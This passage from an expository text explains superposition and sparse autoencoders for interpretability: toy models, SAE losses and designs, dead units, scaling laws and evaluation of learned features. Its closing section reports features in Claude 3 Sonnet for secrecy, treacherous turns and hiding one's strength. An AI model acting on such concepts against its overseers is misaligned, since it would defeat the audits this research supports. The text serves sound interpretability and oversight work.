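Whether the pentagon's benefits outweigh its errors depends on how sparse the features are. An alternative network stores two of the five features at right angles and outputs 0 for the other three. When one feature is active, the pentagon's squared error is 0, and the alternative's is 0.6 on average. When two are active, the pentagon does slightly worse, at 1.3 against 1.2. Its advantage therefore comes mainly from inputs with a single active feature. If each feature is active 5 per cent of the time, only about 10 per cent of the inputs with any active features have more than one, compared with 84 per cent if each feature is active half the time.

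Exact recovery also requires the feature to have size 1. A feature of size 0.5 comes back as 0.276, and anything below 0.309 comes back as 0. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) worked out the loss for one active feature at a time, with sizes spread evenly from 0 to 1. They proved that regular polygons with four to eight corners are critical points, where the slope of the loss is zero. With six features, the loss is 0.069 for a pentagon that leaves one out and 0.048 for a hexagon, which also has a higher local learning coefficient (8.5 against 7). During training, the loss tended to plateau while the network was near one such shape, then drop suddenly as the network moved to another with a higher coefficient.

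### Unequal and correlated features

Small differences between features distort the shapes they form, and larger differences produce a different shape. When Elhage and colleagues made one of the five features in a pentagon rarer, the others moved into its space. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the pentagon collapsed into two opposite pairs and the model stopped representing the rare feature.

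Correlations between features affect how a network arranges them. The toy networks tended to place features that occur together at right angles. When there wasn't room, they placed them side by side, and with even less room, they merged each pair into one direction that represented the sum. Features that never occur together tended to end up opposite each other. In a network with 10 dimensions and two sets of 10 correlated features, the features within each set were nearly orthogonal, even though the network as a whole was in superposition. This suggests that analyzing a narrow type of text might avoid most of the interference, but such an analysis could not support claims about everything a model does.

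These experiments used only simple correlations and treated interference mostly as harmful. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that interference can help when features vary together along a few main directions, because a network can arrange them so that interference from one feature reinforces the correct reading of another. Filtering out noise with a ReLU also requires a direction of about unit length for every feature, and weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, discourages this. Describing features as nearly orthogonal directions plus noise is therefore safest when they are rare and close to independent.

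### Computing in superposition

Storing features is less than what a transformer's MLP layers do, so Elhage and colleagues also trained networks to compute the absolute value of every feature. The inputs now ranged from −1 to 1, and the hidden layer had its own ReLU:

h = ReLU(W₁x)

y′ = ReLU(W₂h + b)

The straightforward way to compute a feature's absolute value uses two neurons, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). With three features and six neurons, the network learned this solution. With 100 features and only 40 neurons, each neuron served one feature when features were active at least 30 per cent of the time. At 10 per cent, a few neurons became slightly polysemantic. At 0.1 per cent, all of them were highly polysemantic, but the network still computed useful approximations.

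One of the networks studied used the same trick twice. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(2a − b/2) and adds half of its value to the output for a and twice its value to the output for b. When b is −1 and a is 0, the neuron's value is 0.5, so the output for b is correctly 1 and the output for a is wrong by only 0.25. When a is 1 and b is 0, the output for a is correct, but the output for b is 4 instead of 0. A second neuron prevents this error by pushing the output for b below zero whenever a is positive, and the final ReLU then sets that output to zero. The trick works because nearly all the interference falls on the output for b, where a single neuron can suppress it.

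Later theoretical work studies how much a network can compute in superposition. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) constructed networks of width d that imitate sparse logical circuits of width about d^1.5, ignoring logarithmic factors, with extra layers to correct accumulating errors. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) proved for a broad class of problems that n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features, far fewer than the exponential number a layer can store. Neither result shows that training finds networks that compute this way. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2026) argues that one later toy task is probably not an example.

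### From toy networks to language models

The 2022 experiments show that ordinary training by gradient descent can produce superposition when features are sparse and the network has fewer dimensions than features. Templeton and colleagues likewise claim only that the experiments show superposition definitely occurs in at least some situations.

The case for superposition in language models was indirect. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that real networks mix clean and polysemantic neurons, as their toy models did, and that Inception v1 has more polysemantic neurons in its later layers, where features are presumably rarer. But polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition, so this match is weak evidence. The toy models also cannot show whether a language model has a discrete list of features, because the researchers built such a list into the toy data.

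One question the paper left open was how to test for superposition directly. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) proposes a test based on sparse autoencoders. It uses the entropy of the learned features' activations to estimate how many neurons a layer would need to carry those features without interference. If the layer has fewer, the test counts this as superposition. The estimate depends on the quality of the autoencoder, but the results qualify one prediction from the toy models. In those models, vulnerability to adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to cause errors) more than tripled as superposition formed, and training on such examples reduced superposition. In the later tests, adversarial training reduced the number of features when the task was hard for the network's size, but allowed it to grow when the network had capacity to spare. *A Toy Model of Interference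 Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) also reinterprets the toy model as a model of weights.

### Three strategies for recovering features

Elhage and colleagues wanted to list every feature in a model, because only a complete list could support a claim that the model lacks some kind of harmful circuit. They identified three ways to get such a list.

The first approach is to train models without superposition. In the toy models, penalizing the sum of the absolute hidden activations was enough to do this, but it raised the loss. The researchers expected a large increase in loss for a language model with a fixed number of neurons, because so many of its features are rare. They thought the increase might be smaller in mixture-of-experts models, which run only some blocks of neurons on each token and so can have more neurons for the same amount of computation.

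A hybrid strategy would reduce superposition a little and decode the rest. The small reduction should hardly increase the loss, because training should settle at a level of superposition where small changes have little effect.

The remaining strategy leaves the model unchanged and searches its activations for an overcomplete set of directions (more directions than dimensions). This does not harm performance, but nobody knows in advance how many directions to look for. Elhage and colleagues imagined factoring a table of millions of neurons by billions of tokens into perhaps a thousand times as many features as neurons. Sparse autoencoders are the main tool for this. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) reports that on toy models, their units match the known features better than the neurons do. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), however, reports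 that they mix correlated features when too few units can be active at once.

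## How a sparse autoencoder extracts features from activations

An autoencoder is a network that learns to output a copy of its own input. Researchers train a sparse autoencoder after the language model is finished, and they keep the language model's weights fixed.

### Encoding, decoding and the loss

Bricken and colleagues first ran their one-layer model on 40 million passages from the Pile, a public collection of text, and recorded the values of its 512 neurons at each token. They kept the vectors from 250 tokens in each passage, 10 billion in all, and shuffled them so that every training batch mixed many texts. They trained the autoencoder on just over 8 billion of these vectors, using each once.

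The encoder turns each vector x into a longer list f, with one number per unit:

f = ReLU(W_e (x − b_d) + b_e)

The decoder rebuilds the vector from that list:

x̂ = b_d + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ

Learned feature i has direction dᵢ, a column of the decoder matrix, and strength fᵢ on this token. b_e and b_d are learned biases. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 directions and looked most closely at one with 4,096, or eight per neuron.

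Training adjusts the matrices and biases to lower the loss

L = average of ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, weighted by λ, is the L1 penalty, which adds up the activations and so pushes them towards zero. Penalising the number of active units, known as L0, would be more direct, but gradient descent can't use that number because it stays the same when an activation changes slightly.

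The factor ‖dᵢ‖, the length of the direction, stops the SAE from lowering the penalty just by rescaling. Without it, the SAE could halve every activation and double the length of every direction, which would halve the penalty and leave the reconstruction unchanged. Repeating this would bring the penalty arbitrarily close to zero. Bricken and colleagues prevented this by fixing every direction at length 1. Templeton and colleagues let the lengths vary and penalised the product of activation and length, as in the formula above. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) calls this second approach probably the most important change to the team's training method since the one-layer paper. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, shows that the two versions have the same best solutions up to scaling, so the change makes training easier without changing its target.

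### Compressed sensing and the choice of a weak method

The encoder must estimate 4,096 feature strengths from 512 neuron values. There are more unknowns than equations, so infinitely many lists f would give the same x. The problem has a useful answer only if nearly all the strengths are zero. Recovering a long sparse vector from a short one is called compressed sensing, and its exact form is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Dictionary learning is harder because it must also find the directions.

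Established dictionary learning methods search for the best feature strengths over many steps. Bricken and colleagues tried several of them but chose the SAE, whose encoder makes one pass through a matrix and a ReLU. They chose it partly because it can train on billions of vectors. They also worried that the stronger methods might recover features that the model itself cannot access from its activations. An MLP layer also applies a matrix and then a ReLU, so an SAE should be about as good as the model at extracting features from superposition.

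This makes it more plausible that learned features are available to the model, but it doesn't prove that the model uses them. The comparison is also inexact for a deep model, because later layers can extract a feature over several steps. Some researchers have since gone back to stronger encoders. Decode Research's *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, the guide to the SAELens software library, describes one that selects units one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before selecting the next. It can be 10 to 100 times slower, but it sometimes explains more of the variance with the same number of active units. According to the guide, this doesn't necessarily make it a better SAE.

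Even the simple encoder doesn't just measure how far x points along each dᵢ, because the vector it uses for a feature can differ from dᵢ. Bricken and colleagues found that when several learned features have similar directions, the encoder's vectors for them point further apart than the directions do, which reduces false alarms. Neel Nanda replicated the work on another one-layer model and found a median cosine of only 0.5 between a unit's encoder vector and its decoder direction.

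### The penalty on the pentagon

The pentagon from the toy models shows how the L1 penalty chooses between explanations, and how it can choose wrongly. Take its five directions at length 1, numbered in order, and suppose that the dictionary already contains all five. Adding the two neighbours of d₁ gives

d₂ + d₅ = 2 cos 72° · d₁ = 0.618 d₁

An activation vector equal to d₁ can therefore be reconstructed exactly in two ways. Feature 1 can be active at strength 1, which gives an L1 penalty of 1, or features 2 and 5 can each be active at strength 1.618, which gives a penalty of 3.236. Both have zero reconstruction error, so the total loss is lower for the first, which is the correct one.

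Suppose features 1 and 3 are both active at strength 1. They are the two neighbours of feature 2, so their sum is 0.618 d₂. The true explanation has a penalty of 2, but feature 2 alone at strength 0.618 has a penalty of only 0.618, so the penalty favours an absent feature over the two that are present. The toy network made the same error on this input.

When one feature or a pair of features could produce exactly the same activation vector, even a better algorithm could not tell from the vector which was active. Using the sparsity penalty amounts to assuming that one feature is a more likely cause than two, which is a good assumption when features are rare.

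A real SAE also learns the directions, which makes the problem more general. Two features at right angles, each at strength 1, add 2 to the sparsity penalty if they have separate units, but a single unit pointing along their sum adds only 1.41. If the dictionary has units to spare and the pair occurs often enough, training can lower the loss by giving the pair its own unit. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, give the example of a unit for "red triangle" in place of one for "red" and one for "triangle". Dorrell describes the extreme case, where there are enough units that one of the best possible solutions gives every data point its own direction. Those directions give no information about how the model organises its features.

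### Dead features

During training, some units stop firing. A unit that outputs zero on every input gets no gradient from the loss above, so it cannot recover. Templeton and colleagues counted a unit as dead if it never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2 per cent of units were dead in their dictionary of 1 million units and 35 per cent in their dictionary of 4 million. In their dictionary of 34 million, 65 per cent were dead, which left about 12 million working units.

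Bricken and colleagues revived dead units by resampling them. Four times during training, they listed the units that had not fired in the previous 12,500 steps. For each dead unit, they drew an input at random, with probability proportional to the square of the SAE's loss on that input, so that badly reconstructed inputs were chosen more often. The input became the unit's new direction. They pointed the unit's encoder vector the same way but made it a fifth of the average length for working units, so that the unit would fire weakly at first and have little effect on the others.

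Other units were nearly dead. They fired on about one token in 10 million, and almost none had a clear meaning. Bricken and colleagues thought these units were an artefact of SAE training and gave no information about the transformer.

By April 2024, Anthropic had stopped resampling because its new training method left fewer than 1 per cent of units dead. Templeton and colleagues used that method but did not get the same result in their largest dictionaries. In OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found that up to 90 per cent of units were dead when they took no countermeasures. They then started each encoder vector in line with its decoder direction and added a second loss, which trains dead units to reconstruct what the working ones miss. With these changes, only 7 per cent of units were dead in a 16-million-unit dictionary for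 GPT-4. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes another remedy, a small penalty on units that do not fire, which gives them a gradient again.

### Shrinkage and the newer designs

The L1 penalty also makes active features look weaker than they are. Suppose that one feature is active at strength a and its direction in the dictionary is exactly right. The SAE then chooses f to minimise

(a − f)² + λf

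The minimum is at f = a − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, a feature of strength 1 comes out as 0.9, a reduction called shrinkage. Gao and colleagues measured shrinkage by freezing the decoder and the set of active units, then searching for the strengths that gave the best reconstruction. In SAEs trained with an L1 penalty, these strengths were higher on average than the encoder's.

*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) describes a related conflict in the ReLU itself, where a unit's bias affects both whether it detects a feature and how strong it estimates that feature to be. Suppose that interference sometimes raises a unit to 0.3 when its feature is absent, and that the unit reaches 1 when the feature is present. Lowering the bias by 0.3 removes the false activations but also reduces the correct activation to 0.7.

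The newer designs separate the two decisions:

| Design | Units that stay active | What sets the sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | All above zero | λ, which also causes shrinkage |
| TopK | The k largest on each token | k, exactly |
| BatchTopK | The n × k largest over a batch of n tokens | k, on average |
| JumpReLU | All above their own learned threshold | A penalty on the number of active units |

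Gao and colleagues used TopK, which needs no L1 penalty, and found no systematic shrinkage. TopK also reconstructed activations better than the ReLU design with the same number of active units. Correcting the feature strengths in the ReLU design closed only part of that gap, so shrinkage was not its only problem. Anthropic also found a significant benefit when it tried to replicate the result.

TopK's weakness is that it gives every token exactly k active units, however much or little there is to represent. BatchTopK instead keeps the strongest units across the whole batch, so k is only the average per token. Suppose k is 1 and a batch has two tokens, one with candidate strengths of 0.9 and 0.8, the other with 0.3 and 0.1. TopK keeps 0.9 and 0.3, while BatchTopK keeps 0.9 and 0.8 and leaves the second token with no active units. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the comparison across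 the batch. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) reports that the number of active units on a token ranged from one to more than 80. BatchTopK consistently reconstructed activations better than TopK. On the model Gemma 2 2B, it had lower reconstruction error than JumpReLU but in most cases did more harm to the model's predictions.

With JumpReLU, a unit outputs zero when its input is below its threshold and outputs the input unchanged when it is above. Neither the jump nor the count of active units has a usable gradient, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate one from the inputs that fall in a narrow window around the threshold. Their reconstructions of Gemma 2 9B activations were as good as TopK's or slightly better. With JumpReLU, researchers can't choose the number of active units in advance.

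Matryoshka SAEs change the loss. They train nested dictionaries, for example the first 4,096 units, the first 8,192 and all 16,384, and each has to reconstruct the activation without help from the units outside it:

L = Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

Here x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m units (the full loss also includes a term against dead units). The aim is to prevent absorption, in which a narrow unit takes over some of the cases of a broad one. In a small model trained on children's stories, a unit for female words stopped firing on "Lily" once a larger dictionary had a separate unit for "Lily". In a Matryoshka SAE, the smallest dictionary may have no such narrow unit, so the loss rises if the broad unit fails to fire on some of its cases. The overall reconstruction is slightly worse as a result. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, notes that the reported gains on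 absorption come from tests about the first letters of words. On board games, where the right features are known, Matryoshka SAEs did no better than other designs.

All of these designs are still in use in 2026. Decode Research lists L1, TopK and Gated SAEs (the last an earlier remedy for shrinkage) as legacy designs and recommends JumpReLU, BatchTopK and a Matryoshka version of BatchTopK. Yet *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a release of SAEs for every layer of seven Qwen models, uses TopK with k at 50 or 100. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which covers other versions of the Qwen models, uses JumpReLU, as does *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), the release for Google's Gemma 3.

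### Choosing the size with scaling laws

An SAE for a large model can have billions of parameters. Bricken and colleagues calculated that a dictionary with 100 directions per neuron would have about 20 billion parameters for a single layer of 10,000 neurons. Training compute grows with the number of units times the number of training steps, so for a fixed amount of compute, a larger dictionary means fewer training steps.

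Templeton and colleagues made that choice with scaling laws, which extrapolate from training runs that use little compute to ones that use more. They worked on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, scaled the activations to a standard size and fixed λ at 5. They then trained SAEs with many combinations of units and steps to find the lowest loss at each compute budget. That loss fell approximately as a power law in compute. The best number of units and the best number of steps also grew as power laws, the number of units somewhat faster. They used this trend to choose the number of steps for the dictionary of 34 million units. To choose the learning rate, they found the best value at several compute budgets, extrapolated, and tested a narrow range around the result. In all three dictionaries, fewer than 300 units were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained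 at least 65 per cent of the variance.

Gao and colleagues fitted a scaling law for GPT-4 in which the error depends on both the number of units and k. One term doesn't shrink as the dictionary grows, and with k = 32 it sets a floor of about 0.20, where 1 is the error from always guessing the average activation. They suggest that the activations may contain noise or other structure that a sparse sum cannot capture. The floor cannot hold at every size, though, because an unlimited dictionary could reconstruct everything with one unit per token. They point out that such a dictionary would be useless. So although a scaling law shows how to reach a low loss with little compute, a low loss does not guarantee good features.

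### Training on activations alone

The loss has no term for the language model's weights or for what later layers do with the activations. If two models produced the same activations at one layer but used them in completely different ways, the SAE would have the same training data, and so the same loss to minimise, for both.

Training an SAE never uses a learned feature's effect on the model's output. Bricken and colleagues saw this as an advantage, because they could use that effect afterwards as an independent check. The disadvantage is that training penalises errors of the same size equally, whether or not the model's behaviour depends on them.

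Some variants train on more than the activations being reconstructed. In 2024 Anthropic proposed adding gradients to the loss so that few features would matter for the output on each token. In a brief trial on a one-layer transformer, the resulting features looked about as good as ordinary ones. End-to-end SAEs train on how the reconstruction changes the model's output, and transcoders learn to predict a layer's output from its input. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that end-to-end training and the Gated design each reportedly need about half as many active units as the L1 design, but that nobody has compared the two under matched conditions.

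Researchers also have no agreed way to measure whether an SAE has found the right features. Anthropic's results for three SAEs on the MLP layer of a one-layer model, each with 131,072 units, show the difficulty:

| λ | Active units per token | Reconstruction error | Share of the MLP's contribution recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.6 | 0.031 | 98.3% |
| 5 | 38.7 | 0.066 | 96.4% |
| 10 | 20.1 | 0.131 | 91.4% |

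If the layer has about 40 features active on a typical token, the middle row is closest to the truth, but we can't determine that from the table. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single measure based on the total information needed to describe the SAE and the data, but it did not generally match their judgement of which features were interpretable. They instead combined inspection by hand, reconstruction error, how often units fired, and tests on toy models.

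The same SAE can look excellent or poor depending on the baseline. Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's residual stream at one layer with the reconstruction from their 16-million-unit SAE. The reconstruction scored 98.2 per cent on a scale where setting the stream to zero scores 0, but the resulting loss only matched that of a model trained with 10 per cent of GPT-4's compute.

Reconstruction error depends on which activations are counted. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports content error separately from total error, because a few huge activations can dominate the total. For one SAE on Gemma 2 2B, the two were almost the same, at 0.24 and 0.23. For one Qwen-Scope SAE, with no activations excluded, the total error was 1.02 and the content error was 178. Researchers often remove such activations before training. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*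 (2026), for example, excludes the token that marks the start of a text and any activation more than ten times the reference size. Error figures from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers exclude the same activations.

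## Evidence from activation patterns: what the learned features respond to

A label based on the texts that activate a learned feature is only a guess until someone tests it on other texts.

### The Arabic-script feature

Bricken and colleagues started with learned features whose descriptions a computer could check. One unit in their dictionary of 4,096 seemed to fire on Arabic script, which Farsi and Urdu also use. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, keeps Arabic characters in blocks of their own, so the researchers could score any string s without involving the SAE:

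score(s) = log( P(s | Arabic script) / P(s) )

A positive score means that the string is more likely in Arabic-script text than in the training data as a whole. They used this score as a proxy for the concept and asked two questions about the feature. Specificity is how often the concept is present when the feature is active. Sensitivity is how often the feature is active when the concept is present. (Statisticians call the former precision and use "specificity" for something else.)

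Arabic script accounts for 0.13 per cent of all tokens but 81 per cent of the tokens on which the feature fires, about 620 times its normal share. Specificity rises with activation strength, from 25 per cent when the feature is barely active to 98 per cent when the activation is above 5.

The feature also misses some Arabic. In a random sample, it failed to fire on five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic word for "the", and another learned feature fired there instead. When the tokenizer splits an Arabic character into several tokens, this feature typically fires only on the last one, while a different feature fires on the first. Over 40 million tokens, the correlation between the feature and the proxy was 0.74, a figure lowered by both false positives and misses. If the feature and the proxy were each either on or off, the correlation for something this rare would be roughly the square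 root of specificity times sensitivity, and sensitivity would be near 68 per cent. Real activations are graded, so this is only a rough estimate.

The SAE's Arabic feature is spread over many neurons rather than matching a single one, and 27 neurons have coefficients of at least 0.1 in magnitude. Bricken and colleagues looked at the 20 strongest examples for each of the 512 neurons and found only one neuron with any Arabic, in a single example. The neuron whose activity best matched the feature responds to a mixture of non-English languages, and Arabic is only a small part of that mixture, so someone studying the neurons one at a time would have missed the feature.

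The same test gave correlations of 0.8 for a DNA feature, 0.55 for a Hebrew feature and 0.38 for a feature that fires on base64, a way of writing binary data as text. A low correlation can come from errors in the proxy. The DNA proxy matched only the letters A, T, C and G, so it missed sequences with spaces in them, and in all but two of the disagreements the researchers displayed, the feature had fired on DNA. The base64 proxy was too broad and also matched hexadecimal strings, which have their own learned feature.

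Bricken and colleagues chose these four features because they are easy to check. No simple formula detects, say, text about fantasy games.

### Rating ordinary features

To judge how interpretable the typical feature is, team member Adam Jermyn rated learned features and neurons without knowing which were which. The team divided each unit's range, from zero to its maximum, into 11 equal intervals and sampled texts from each. The rubric covered Jermyn's confidence in an explanation, how specific it was, and how well it fitted both the activating texts and the output tokens that the unit promotes. Jermyn rated 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. A score above 8 counted as quite interpretable, and 0 meant that Jermyn could not form a hypothesis.

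One rater from the team that built the tool made these ratings, but the rating was blind and the gap was large, so bias is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The ratings also leave out the 460 units, out of 4,096, that never or almost never fired.

For larger samples, the team used automated interpretability, following a method that Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced for neurons. Claude read texts marked with the activations of a feature or neuron and wrote an explanation. It then predicted the activation at each token of new text, using only the explanation. The score was the rank correlation between predicted and true activations over 60 snippets of nine tokens each. Learned features scored significantly higher than neurons.

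Claude also used the explanations to predict which output tokens each unit promotes. It was right 74 per cent of the time for features and 58 per cent for neurons, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. This is a more demanding check because the explanations were based only on the texts that activate the unit.

### From one layer to Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues used a language model to judge the specificity of features in Claude 3 Sonnet, because most of the concepts that interested them can't be defined by a formula. For each of four hand-picked features, Claude 3 Opus read about 1,000 activating examples and rated how well the feature's description fitted each one, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). All the strongly activating examples fitted the description well.

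One of the four, from the dictionary of 34 million units, responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Its strongest activations are almost all on references to the bridge, and its weaker ones include other bridges and monuments. The researchers also tested it on the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek, after removing any English in parentheses. In every case, this feature had the highest average activation in the dictionary. It also responds to pictures of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text, so it can't be tracking a particular string of letters.

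With another feature, the researchers designed inputs to separate competing descriptions. It fired on a Python function in which someone had misspelled the variable "right" as "rihgt". It also fired on the same mistake in C and Scheme, so it wasn't specific to Python. It did not fire on "rihgt" in a set of walking directions in English, so it wasn't a general typo detector. And it fired on code that divided by zero, which contains no typo at all. Templeton and colleagues concluded that it represents a broad variety of errors in code, though they suspect that many other features represent errors too. A list of top examples would not have ruled out the narrower descriptions so cleanly. (Forcing the feature on or off also changes what Sonnet writes, which is evidence of a different kind.)

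The learned features might just be copies of neurons in earlier MLP layers, since those layers all write to the residual stream that these SAEs read. The researchers took a random subset of features from the dictionary of 1 million and compared each one with every neuron in every earlier layer. For 82 per cent of the features, even the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less. This rules out simple copying for most features, but a random direction in the stream would probably pass the same test. The stronger evidence is that when Claude 3 Opus explained 100 random features and 100 random neurons and predicted their activations, it did significantly better on the features.

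### Rare concepts need large dictionaries

Sonnet can list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them. Templeton and colleagues looked for a learned feature for each borough. They gave Sonnet a prompt that mentioned the borough and took the five features most active on the last token. Sonnet then explained those features, and a human rater judged whether any explanation singled out that borough. Even the largest dictionary had features for only about 60 per cent of the boroughs.

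Whether a concept has its own feature depends largely on how often people write about it. The researchers tested 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. In each dictionary, a concept had an even chance of a feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of working units:

| Units in the dictionary | Dead | Working units | Frequency that gives even odds of a feature |
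|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | about 1 million | just under 1 in 1 million tokens |
| 4 million | 35% | about 2.7 million | just under 1 in 2.7 million |
| 34 million | 65% | about 12 million | just under 1 in 12 million |

If the trend continues, capturing a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would require a dictionary with about a billion working units. A missing feature therefore does not show that the model lacks the concept. A combination of other features may also capture the same information. For example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together specify New York City.

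The cause of the pattern is less clear. The SAEs' training text was very similar to Sonnet's, so a concept that was rare in one was also rare in the other. The threshold may reflect what Sonnet learned, or only what the SAEs had enough examples to learn.

### Strong and weak activations

The 20 texts that activate a unit most strongly are a tiny, extreme sample of the texts on which it fires. Many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic in such a sample, which is why Jermyn rated the whole range of activations. The same problem affects learned features to a lesser degree. In Jermyn's rating, too, higher activation intervals fitted the proposed explanations better than lower ones.

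A small error in the direction the SAE learned could make a unit's weaker activations less specific than its strongest ones. Suppose a unit is meant to detect feature f, but its encoder vector is tilted 20 degrees towards an unrelated feature g, which is at right angles to f. Ignoring the bias, the unit's activation is 0.94 when only f is present at strength 1, and 0.34 when only g is. Its strongest examples then all contain f, but the weaker ones are a mixture of examples with f and examples with only g.

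Templeton and colleagues list other explanations. Activation strength might represent Sonnet's confidence that the concept is present. The feature might respond fully to central cases and weakly to related ones, as the bridge feature seems to with other San Francisco landmarks. Interference from overlapping features could disturb Sonnet itself, or the researchers' label for the feature could be slightly wrong. The firing pattern alone doesn't distinguish explanations that are facts about Sonnet from those that are faults in the SAE or the label.

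Both Anthropic teams worry less about weak activations because strong ones have more effect on the output. In the one-layer model, a feature's effect on the logits is roughly proportional to its activation, but Bricken and colleagues call the argument heuristic for deeper models.

Weak activations still carry some information about what a feature responds to. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, tested this with a game that needs no written description of the feature. The player sees five snippets, four that activate a feature to a similar degree and one that doesn't activate it, and has to pick the odd one out. On 56 features from a small open model, human players (the authors themselves) averaged 65 per cent overall and 78 per cent with the strongest activations, compared with 20 per cent for random guessing. Their accuracy was lower with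 weak activations but still well above chance. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores on the same features had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human scores.

In another version, all five snippets activate the feature, but one activates it at a different strength. When that snippet was of the weakest kind and the other four were of the strongest, Llama 3.1 70B picked it out 51 per cent of the time. If most features had one meaning and were either present or absent, strength would carry no information and the score would be close to the 20 per cent expected from guessing.

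### Cases that a feature misses

Templeton and colleagues found sensitivity harder to measure than specificity. Measuring specificity requires only texts on which the feature fires, which are easy to collect. Measuring sensitivity requires texts that contain the concept whether or not the feature fires, and these are hard to gather without bias. A label that is too broad can also make a feature seem insensitive. For example, a feature that responds only to reports of bridge closures will seem to miss most of its cases if it is labeled "bridges".

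Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested features without using their labels. They showed a language model 15 snippets that activate a feature and asked it to write ten more like them. The feature's sensitivity is the share of new snippets on which it fires. In an SAE with about a million units for Gemma 2 2B, they tested 1,347 features with high automated interpretability scores. Of these, 82 fired on half of the new snippets or fewer, and 23 of those fired on a fifth or fewer.

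These failures do not seem to be due to poor imitation. Annotators who didn't know each snippet's source rated 79 per cent of the failed imitations as indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83 per cent of snippets that had activated the feature.

Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew, from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 units to 0.85–0.87 with a million. A larger dictionary has features for rarer concepts, but on average each feature misses more of its cases. Matryoshka SAEs, which are designed to prevent one common kind of miss, showed the same decline.

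These averages may be too favourable. Tian and colleagues excluded features with fewer than 15 examples in 2 million tokens, and features that often stopped firing when the text was shortened. At a million units, this removed 79 per cent of the features, so the results provide little evidence about rare features or those that depend on long contexts.

### How far to trust automated scores

Nobody can read the examples for millions of features, so large comparisons depend on scores from language models. In simulation, the scoring model predicts the feature's activation at each token. Two other common tests, detection and fuzzing, take less compute. In detection, the model uses an explanation to predict whether a snippet activates the feature. In fuzzing, it evaluates whether marked tokens in the snippet fit the explanation.

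van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured how much such scores depend on incidental choices. They varied the body of text, the random draw of examples, the model that writes the explanations and the wording of the explanations, for SAEs on Pythia-160M and the larger Apertus-8B. On every measure, these choices together accounted for more of the variation in scores than the design of the SAE did. For simulation on Pythia, the random draw alone accounted for 59 per cent and the design for less than 7. Detection was the most stable test, and fuzzing was unreliable in every condition.

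Some of the variation between bodies of text may be real, because a feature can be specific to one kind of writing. But scores also changed when only the random draw did, which this can't explain. Average scores stayed fairly steady across most conditions, while the scores of individual features rose and fell. On simulation and detection, the ten best features from one draw overlapped with the ten best from another about as much as chance would predict. It is therefore safer to conclude that learned features beat neurons on average than that a particular feature is among the most interpretable.

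A high score may not require a good explanation. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing SAE features. The software behind the tests had marked an average of 3.6 tokens in snippets that don't activate the feature and 1.9 in snippets that do. Chen wrote a rule that ignores the explanation and only counts marks. Given the number of marks in the non-activating snippets, the rule was right 96.9 per cent of the time, averaged over the two kinds of snippet. Language models that read the explanations were right 83.8 per cent of the time. A version of the rule that didn't need that number scored 90.2 per cent on 500 new features from GPT-2 Small, against 84.4 for the language models, though a small sample from Gemma gave no clear result.

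The language models may not have used the shortcut, since the score of the one model retested hardly changed when Chen removed it. Explanations also carry information. On ordinary text without such cues, one scoring model's predictions had a correlation of 0.331 with the true activations when it had the right explanations, and 0.013 when it had shuffled ones. Chen found no evidence that published rankings are wrong, but the level of a score means little unless researchers also report what a rule that doesn't use the explanation would score on the same items.

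### Features about deception

Templeton and colleagues found features in Sonnet for secrecy, treacherous turns, and biding one's time while hiding one's strength. They warn against inferring too much from these features, because knowing about lies is different from telling them. A feature whose top examples are stories of betrayal is good evidence that the model represents betrayal as a topic, but the same feature might be active when the model summarises a novel or warns a user about fraud. Templeton and colleagues make a similar point about a feature for dangerous AI, which might be active when Sonnet explains that its training was meant to make it harmless.

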